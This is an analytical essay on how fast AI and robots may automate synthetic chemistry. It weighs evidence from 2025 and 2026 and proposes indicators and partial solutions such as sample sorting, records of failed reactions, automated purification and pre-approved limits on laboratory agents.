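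LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked an expert panel five questions about AI in science, none of them about laboratory automation, but its forecast for mathematics is still instructive. In August and September 2025, the typical expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and that he had found it with the company's AI.

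The panel may have been careful despite this one result, since events with a 10% chance do happen. The result shows how quickly AI can advance on problems where a computer can check every step of an answer, but a proposed synthesis can't be checked that way because somebody has to run it.

### The case for fast progress

Optimists point first to jobs that software has already taken over. According to MIT News, chemists still had to write the recipes for MIT's robotic platform in 2019. By 2026, Molecule.one's Maria was writing its own recipes, and onepot's agent Phil had developed the procedures for all seven of the company's reactions.

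Cheap software also makes small jobs worth automating. In *AI co-scientist startup CTO on 'hypothesis slop,' deterministic code* (Buntz, 2026), Ryan Kosai of the start-up Potato says that two years earlier nobody would have paid an engineer to program a robot for a single experiment with 300 samples. A person would have spent six hours pipetting instead. Now an AI model can write the program for almost nothing. Kosai's company sells software for this purpose, but his argument is sound wherever a lab already has an unused robot that can do the work.

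Robots are benefiting from general training. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute in which a robot model that was trained broadly and then practiced particular tasks matched or beat specialist models on nearly all of those tasks. A Chinese battery maker says its humanoid robots plug in flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability.

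A slow robot can still be useful because it can work longer hours than a person. Rivière and Denain find that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that takes three times as long but works 20 hours a day does 83% of what a person does in eight hours. One that takes ten times as long does 25%, which may still be worthwhile if the robot is cheap.

Optimists can also point to DNA synthesis. Har Gobind Khorana's account of the first synthesis of an artificial gene filled eight papers and 400 pages, according to Chemistry World. Chemists then developed a way of growing the DNA chain on a solid support and a coupling reaction with a yield close to 100%, and the process became fully automated. Similar advances in organic synthesis could make present trends irrelevant.

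Charles River predicts that by 2036 the traditional wet laboratory will be almost unrecognisable, with AI running hundreds or thousands of experiments overnight. The company has a commercial interest because it sells laboratory services, but its prediction gives a clear date against which it can be checked.

### The case for slow progress

Carroll, who trained as a plant biologist, expects automation to spread task by task, starting with procedures that laboratories run in huge numbers. He thinks most other laboratory work will be automated only when robots can do skilled jobs in general, such as plumbing and electrical work.

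He gives an example from the first year of his doctorate, when he needed to keep damaged plant cells healthy. Coconut water helped, but nobody knew all the ingredients responsible, and harsh processing destroyed the effect. So he cycled to a shop, bought a coconut and cracked it open in the laboratory. If a machine had done all his gene cloning, he says, he would have spent the extra time at the microscope. Organic chemists face similar practical problems, such as the students' insoluble product or the reaction that needed a particular tube.

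Robots are still weak at such unplanned work. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that few demonstrations showed a robot transferring a skill to new objects or places, and they advised readers not to assume that robots can do this. One company's robot could turn a key in a lock, but it took about five times as long as a person, and nobody had shown it working on other locks. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult household tasks. Furniture assembly was at an early research stage.

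An agent's errors compound over a long workflow, just as failures do over a long synthetic route. Better models will make fewer errors, but Briefly Bio's *Agents and Lab Automation* points out that robot makers publish much less documentation than software companies, so a model has less to learn from. Briefly Bio sells software that checks such workflows, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risk.

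More ideas don't help if testing them is the slow part. Kosai complains of "hypothesis slop", meaning large numbers of AI-generated ideas that somebody still has to test with real materials. He says people usually do the laboratory work even when AI systems propose good hypotheses.

### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement is about how well AI models' skill at digital tasks transfers to physical laboratory work. Optimists expect a model that understands chemistry to learn new equipment quickly, as the Toronto agents did when they taught a robot to open an instrument drawer. Sceptics reply that a model can't reason about an event that no sensor recorded. The experiments of 2026 support the optimists on writing instructions and controlling machines, but they support the sceptics on detecting faults in the flask, which people often had to find.

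Robot dexterity matters less if the chemistry can be done without it. The onepot platform does most of its work with pipetting robots, standard vials and a chromatography instrument, so it needs little dexterity. Progress therefore depends heavily on whether chemists will redesign their work to suit machines.

Seeberger estimated that a useful machine would need the 30 to 35 reliable reactions that drug companies depend on. By that standard, onepot's seven reactions are about a fifth of what is needed. Martin Burke instead wants to make almost everything with one kind of coupling. He told Chemistry World that about 5,000 building blocks could be used to make three-quarters of the 260,000 known small natural products. Wagen admires the approach but noted in 2024 that few others had adopted it.

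Redesign may take many years, as the work on sugars shows. Sugars branch, and every new link creates another stereocentre, so the methods for DNA and peptides can't be used unchanged. Seeberger's group needed almost 20 years to bring a sugar synthesiser and its building blocks to market. AI might considerably shorten the development of new reactions, but chemists would still have to test them on many ingredients.

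Both cases could be right for different chemists. A medicinal chemist who wants to block a protein can often choose another molecule if the first is hard to make, so a machine that can run a few dozen reactions might meet most needs. Progress for that chemist could be very fast, but it could take decades for a chemist who wants one particular natural product and can't substitute an easier one.

### Indicators to watch

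The most useful measure would be human interventions per completed step. An observer would count every time a person decided, corrected or handled something, including during steps that eventually failed, then divide by the number of steps that gave a verified product. If people stepped in 24 times during an eight-step synthesis and every step succeeded, the figure would be three.

Li and colleagues propose a related measure,

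*R*ₕ = *N*(gate) / *N*(decision)

where *N*(gate) is the number of points at which a person must approve something and *N*(decision) is the number of important decisions in the workflow. Five approvals in 50 decisions give 10%. This is a good measure of planned supervision, but it would stay at 10% even if a technician had also rescued the robot 20 times.

*Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) suggests recording the longest time a laboratory runs without human input and the number of commands it completes in that time. Both are easy to log, but repetitive work increases them. The robot that performed a single titration for almost eight hours would have a high score for running time, and filling one plate of quantum-dot mixtures added 236 commands to the count.

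Success on targets chosen by outsiders would be a better test of a platform's range. Chemists with no stake in the platform could choose molecules that its builders hadn't seen, and the builders would report every attempt, including the failures. Using more targets would give a more precise estimate of the success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 60%, while 30 out of 100 narrow it to about 20% to 40%.

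Other signs would help to decide between the two cases:

- How many days does each stage take, including the wait for chemicals? If only planning gets faster, the total will barely move.
- How many kinds of reaction can a platform run reliably, and how much work by engineers does each new one need?
- Does an agent that works in one laboratory also work in another with different equipment?
- What share of AI-planned routes do chemists run without changing them?

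Carroll's prediction can be tested. He will have been wrong about the order if robots start doing one-off laboratory jobs long before they can repair a sink.

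## Which partial solutions would help before laboratories are fully automated?

Partial solutions can save chemists a lot of work long before a laboratory is fully automated. Each option in the table takes over or simplifies one job and leaves the rest to people.

| Option | What it needs | What it saves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic processing of raw instrument files | Files that software can open | Waiting, and a few minutes per sample | Small peaks vanish without warning |
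| Sorting samples into clear matches and doubtful ones | Software whose confidence matches its accuracy | Much of the expert checking | It clears wrong compounds |
| An assistant that proposes the next diagnostic test | A full account of what happened at the bench | Uninformative overnight reactions | The true cause isn't on its list |
| Machine-readable records of failed reactions | A few minutes of a chemist's time per reaction | Repeats of known failures | Guesses enter the record as facts |
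| A restricted menu of reliable reactions | Compatible building blocks | Development work on each step | Many targets are out of reach |
| Automated purification | Standard containers and methods | Days per plate | It loses product or keeps the wrong isomer |
| A shared or remote laboratory | Complete written procedures | The cost of idle machines | Queues, and no one on site who knows the chemistry |

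Sorting is probably the best place to start, because laboratories already collect the data and the software never touches a flask.

### Sorting a hundred samples a day

Sorting software could reduce the time experts spend checking samples. It compares each sample's data with the expected structure, then either clears the sample or passes it to a person. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 samples a day and an expert needs 30 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 50 hours a day, enough work for six full-time chemists. If the software clears 70, people check the other 30 and a random one in ten of the cleared samples. Those 37 checks take 18.5 hours, saving 31.5 hours a day.

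The real saving would be smaller, because the software will mostly clear the easy samples. If the 70 easy ones took 20 minutes each and the 30 hard ones took 53, the original total would still be 50 hours, but about 29 hours of work would remain after sorting.

Wrong samples that get through also take up time later, when a chemist tries to work out why the next reaction failed. Suppose each one adds five hours of work. In the next table, every check again takes 30 minutes, and people are assumed to always reach the right answer.

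| Cleared samples that are wrong | Wrong samples missed per day | Total hours per day | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 34 | 16 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 50 | 0 |
| 15% | 9.5 | 66 | −16 |

Overconfident software that reports 98% certainty and is right 90% of the time therefore saves nothing.

Random rechecks would expose such software quickly. With seven wrong samples among the 70, one day's rechecks have a 54% chance of finding at least one, and five days' rechecks have a 98% chance. Showing that software is reliable takes longer. A laboratory needs about 150 rechecks without an error, or just over four working weeks of rechecks, to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%. The rechecks should include a different measurement where possible.

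The laboratory also has to decide how doubtful a sample must be before a person looks at it. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *C* > *t*

where *p* is the probability that the sample is wrong, *C* is the number of hours a missed error would cost and *t* is the number of hours a check takes. Here the threshold is 0.5 / 5, or 10%. It should vary with the use of the sample. If an error in one well of a screening plate costs an hour, the threshold is 50%. If an error halfway through a long route costs a 40-hour week, it is just over 1%.

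The formula needs true probabilities, but overconfident software understates the risk of error. The laboratory can correct for this by grouping past samples by the risk the software stated and counting the errors in each group. If the software was wrong about 15 of 100 samples with a stated risk of 3%, the laboratory should treat 3% as 15%. It has to repeat the count when the chemistry changes, because the error rate will change too.

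### From the instrument to the next test

Software can't sort samples until it has turned the raw files into lists of peaks. Automating this step saves little labour, since the operator in Anthropic's test of raw NMR data needed less than two minutes to do it by hand. The main benefit is that processing can start as soon as a measurement ends, even at night.

Even established software can miss small peaks. Liu and colleagues put an agent in charge of an LC-MS instrument and compared its results with those from the manufacturer's program. The two agreed well on the larger peaks, but the manufacturer's program listed no product peak smaller than about 8% of the largest one, while the agent's analysis found peaks of about 1%. A database that stored "not detected" as zero would record several weak reactions as complete failures.

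A debugging assistant would do the kind of calculation shown earlier for the failed Suzuki coupling and suggest the next test, such as an NMR spectrum of the boronic acid. A chemist would run the test and report the result.

As their next step, Liu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which the agent would choose a reaction and an operator or approved machine would prepare it. The agent's thinking time would hardly matter, because in most of their simulated campaigns it totaled 10 to 24 minutes, while each measurement took 15 minutes.

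The assistant would depend entirely on the chemist's account of the experiment, which might not mention a bottle left open overnight. Its tools could also give misleading results. In the Crucible benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that agents often submitted chemically invalid answers after their software had run without errors. For example, a quantum-chemical calculation with the wrong number of unpaired electrons can finish normally and return a plausible energy. A good assistant would therefore show its probabilities and, before the test, state which result would count against its leading explanation.

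### Recording what went wrong

A useful record separates the result of the reaction from what happened afterwards. Suppose LC-MS shows a 60% yield in a crude mixture, but the chemist isolates only 5% because the rest stayed on the filter. If the notebook records only the 5%, a model trained on it will learn that the reactants barely react.

*Are the historically available experimental data valid for the AI prediction* (Ryabukhin and Volochnyuk, 2026) describes Enamine's records of several thousand attempts at one reaction over more than 20 years, including many failures. All the algorithms performed similarly at predicting isolated yields, which suggests that the data were the main limitation. Most prediction errors came from technical faults or workflow mistakes. The models more reliably predicted whether the standard procedure would deliver the compound at all, and they could also flag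 suspicious records for chemists to re-examine.

A record that avoids these problems would include:

- the source and purity of each ingredient
- the amount of product in the crude mixture and, separately, the amount isolated
- the raw instrument files
- an outcome from a fixed list, such as "no reaction", "wrong product", "lost in workup" or "machine fault"
- how sure the chemist is of the cause

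*The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of reactions between solids, already works much like this. Each entry gives the ingredients' product numbers and purities. Experts choose the outcome from a controlled vocabulary and score the quality of the analysis from 1 to 3, and the A-Lab's software fills in most of the other fields.

Chemists are more likely to keep such records if they take little time. If each record takes three extra minutes and one in 50 saves a colleague eight hours of wasted work, the laboratory saves eight hours for every two and a half spent on records.

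Data on failed reactions can also improve prediction software. ChemistryViews describes a study that deliberately degraded the data for four common reactions. Adding experimental error did the least harm, while leaving out failed reactions had a fundamental effect. *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of negative data when successes are scarce. With 22 successful reactions, ordinary training did not improve the model, which predicted 54.9% of test products correctly. A method that also learned from 748 negative examples reached 58.6%. With 220 successes, however, ordinary training reached 68.5% and beat the new method. The negative examples came from a computed dataset, but the method also gave a small improvement on real reactions run on plates.

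Old records are harder to use. Carson reports in *Data foundations* (2026) that AstraZeneca's early chemical development group outsources 70% to 80% of its chemistry, and that the reports it gets back vary in quality and often contain structures as pictures. When one report mentioned only "the phosphine ligand", a language model guessed which phosphine it was. A guess like that is worse than a blank in a database. Public data have similar faults. The Crucible team found that one reaction database labels palladium, a catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions.

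Lab records should also preserve the doubts in handwritten notes. *Notes2Skills* (Liu et al.) gives the example of a chemist who sees unreacted starting material and suggests doubling the catalyst next time. A record should keep the observation, which is evidence, separate from the suggestion, which is only an idea.

### A shorter menu of reactions

Automating synthesis is much easier if the robot runs only reliable reactions whose products can all be purified the same way. The best-known example uses Martin Burke's building blocks, which stick to silica until a different solvent releases them. Burke said in Scientific American's *Machine Stitches Complex Molecules at Touch of a Button* that he didn't know how his team could have automated the process without this purification method.

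The early machines took about a day to form each carbon–carbon bond. According to Chemistry World, Burke's team then developed a version of the silica-binding group that is more than 1,000 times as stable, so it survives the conditions used for faster reactions. *Rapid automated iterative small molecule synthesis* reports that a redesigned machine works about ten times as fast. At that speed, five bonds would take about half a day instead of five days if nothing failed.

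Even if a robot's menu covers most reactions, most long routes may include at least one that it lacks. If the menu covered 90% of the steps chemists needed, and the missing steps were distributed at random, only 43% of eight-step routes would consist entirely of menu reactions. People could do the missing steps by hand, but the robot would have to wait for them.

Robots also waste time when they run only one kind of reaction at once. In *Drug discovery's weakest link*, Gaston-Mathé (2026) proposes grouping reactions by the temperatures and times they tolerate. For example, an amide coupling that works between 25 and 50 °C could share a heating block at 45 °C with another reaction that needs 40 to 60 °C. This is a sensible way to fill an expensive machine, but Gaston-Mathé, who runs the drug-discovery software company Iktos, gives no measurements of the time saved.

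### Automating purification

Purification is a good target for partial automation because it delays so many experiments. *Parallel purification of microscale libraries via automated solid phase extraction* (Wleklinski, Carpenter and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to purify many samples side by side. In solid-phase extraction, each mixture passes through a small cartridge that holds some compounds more strongly than others, and changing the solvent releases the compounds it held. This is simpler than running a separate column for every sample, but it works only if the product and the impurities behave differently enough on the cartridge.

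Chromatography can separate compounds that are more alike. Virscidian's *Microscale Automated High-Throughput Purification of Libraries* reports that Novartis cut the time to purify a 96-well plate from over a week to 42 hours, using Virscidian's software to make the decisions. The success rate was 84.4% and the average purity was 94.1%, which is good enough for many first tests of drug candidates.

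The success rate of purification matters much more in a long synthesis than on a plate of separate compounds. On a full plate, the laboratory would lose about 15 of 96 compounds and could test the rest. In an eight-step route, all eight purifications would succeed only about 26% of the time.

Buying a better chromatography instrument may not help much, because much of the work happens before and after the separation. TTP's *Addressing purification bottlenecks for drug discovery* points out that automated instruments already need little attention while they run. Chemists spend their time loading samples, drying the collected liquid and moving material between machines.

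### Sharing the machines

A small laboratory can't keep such equipment busy. If a platform costs $100,000 a year and runs for 900 hours, each hour costs $111. If several laboratories share it and it runs for 5,000 hours, each hour costs $20.

However, sharing machines creates queues. If jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length, they wait about one and a half times the average job length when the machine is busy 60% of the time, and nine times when it is busy 90% of the time. Shipping adds more delay, so a remote laboratory suits a plate of 96 reactions better than a quick NMR spectrum in the middle of debugging.

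Outside laboratories also need procedures that their staff can follow without knowing the project, and they have to return the raw data as well as a report. Without the raw data, the customer may never learn that a solution turned cloudy or that someone repeated a step. Customers also can't assume, for financial reasons, that a facility will still be available in five years. Gaston-Mathé notes that Eli Lilly sold one of the world's most advanced automated synthesis laboratories.

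### The human cost of partial automation

Software that takes over the easy cases leaves people with less practice for the hard ones. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the hard cases also require more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Even highly motivated people monitoring a machine can't pay close attention to its display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

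Bainbridge also feared that automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Leonel da Silva and colleagues expect the same in self-driving laboratories, where young chemists may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong. In the sorting example, chemists would see 37 samples a day instead of 100, including 30 that the software couldn't settle. A beginner would see few ordinary spectra from which to learn what normal looks like.

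The best recent evidence is mixed and comes from medicine, where AI helps doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. After AI came into routine use, they found a potentially precancerous growth in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

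Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest loss.

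These doctors still did every procedure themselves. A chemist whose columns all run automatically gets no practice, so the loss of skill could be greater in the laboratory.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Chemists could do this with little extra work by running one column in ten themselves. The random rechecks would also help, because they give people ordinary samples as well as difficult ones. A laboratory should subtract the time spent on this practice from the time it expects automation to save. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because their operators rarely step in.

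### Limits on what an agent may do

Laboratories can also set an agent's limits before a run instead of relying on a person to catch a bad command in time. In the LC-MS project, a researcher approved the limits, and the agent needed no further permission as long as it stayed within them. People could therefore make the important decisions when they had time to think.

This is a better design than asking someone to approve hundreds of routine actions, which would soon become a reflex. But people step in only for exceptional decisions, which makes Bainbridge's problem worse unless they also practise. The team did not test the emergency stop during the real campaign, or a case in which a warning sign pauses the work until a person decides what to do. A laboratory should rehearse both before it leaves an agent alone overnight.

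Help with debugging a synthesis could also benefit someone who wants to make something harmful, so laboratories need safeguards that don't depend on the user's good intentions. They can screen requests and customers, have a qualified person review plans, and keep people in control of the equipment. In the Chan–Lam project, chemists chose the experiments, but OpenAI also relied on a system designed to refuse harmful requests and a model that had undergone evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks control which actions reach the LC-MS machine but don't judge whether an experiment is hazardous, and suggest adding a separate chemical-safety review before anyone approves a campaign.
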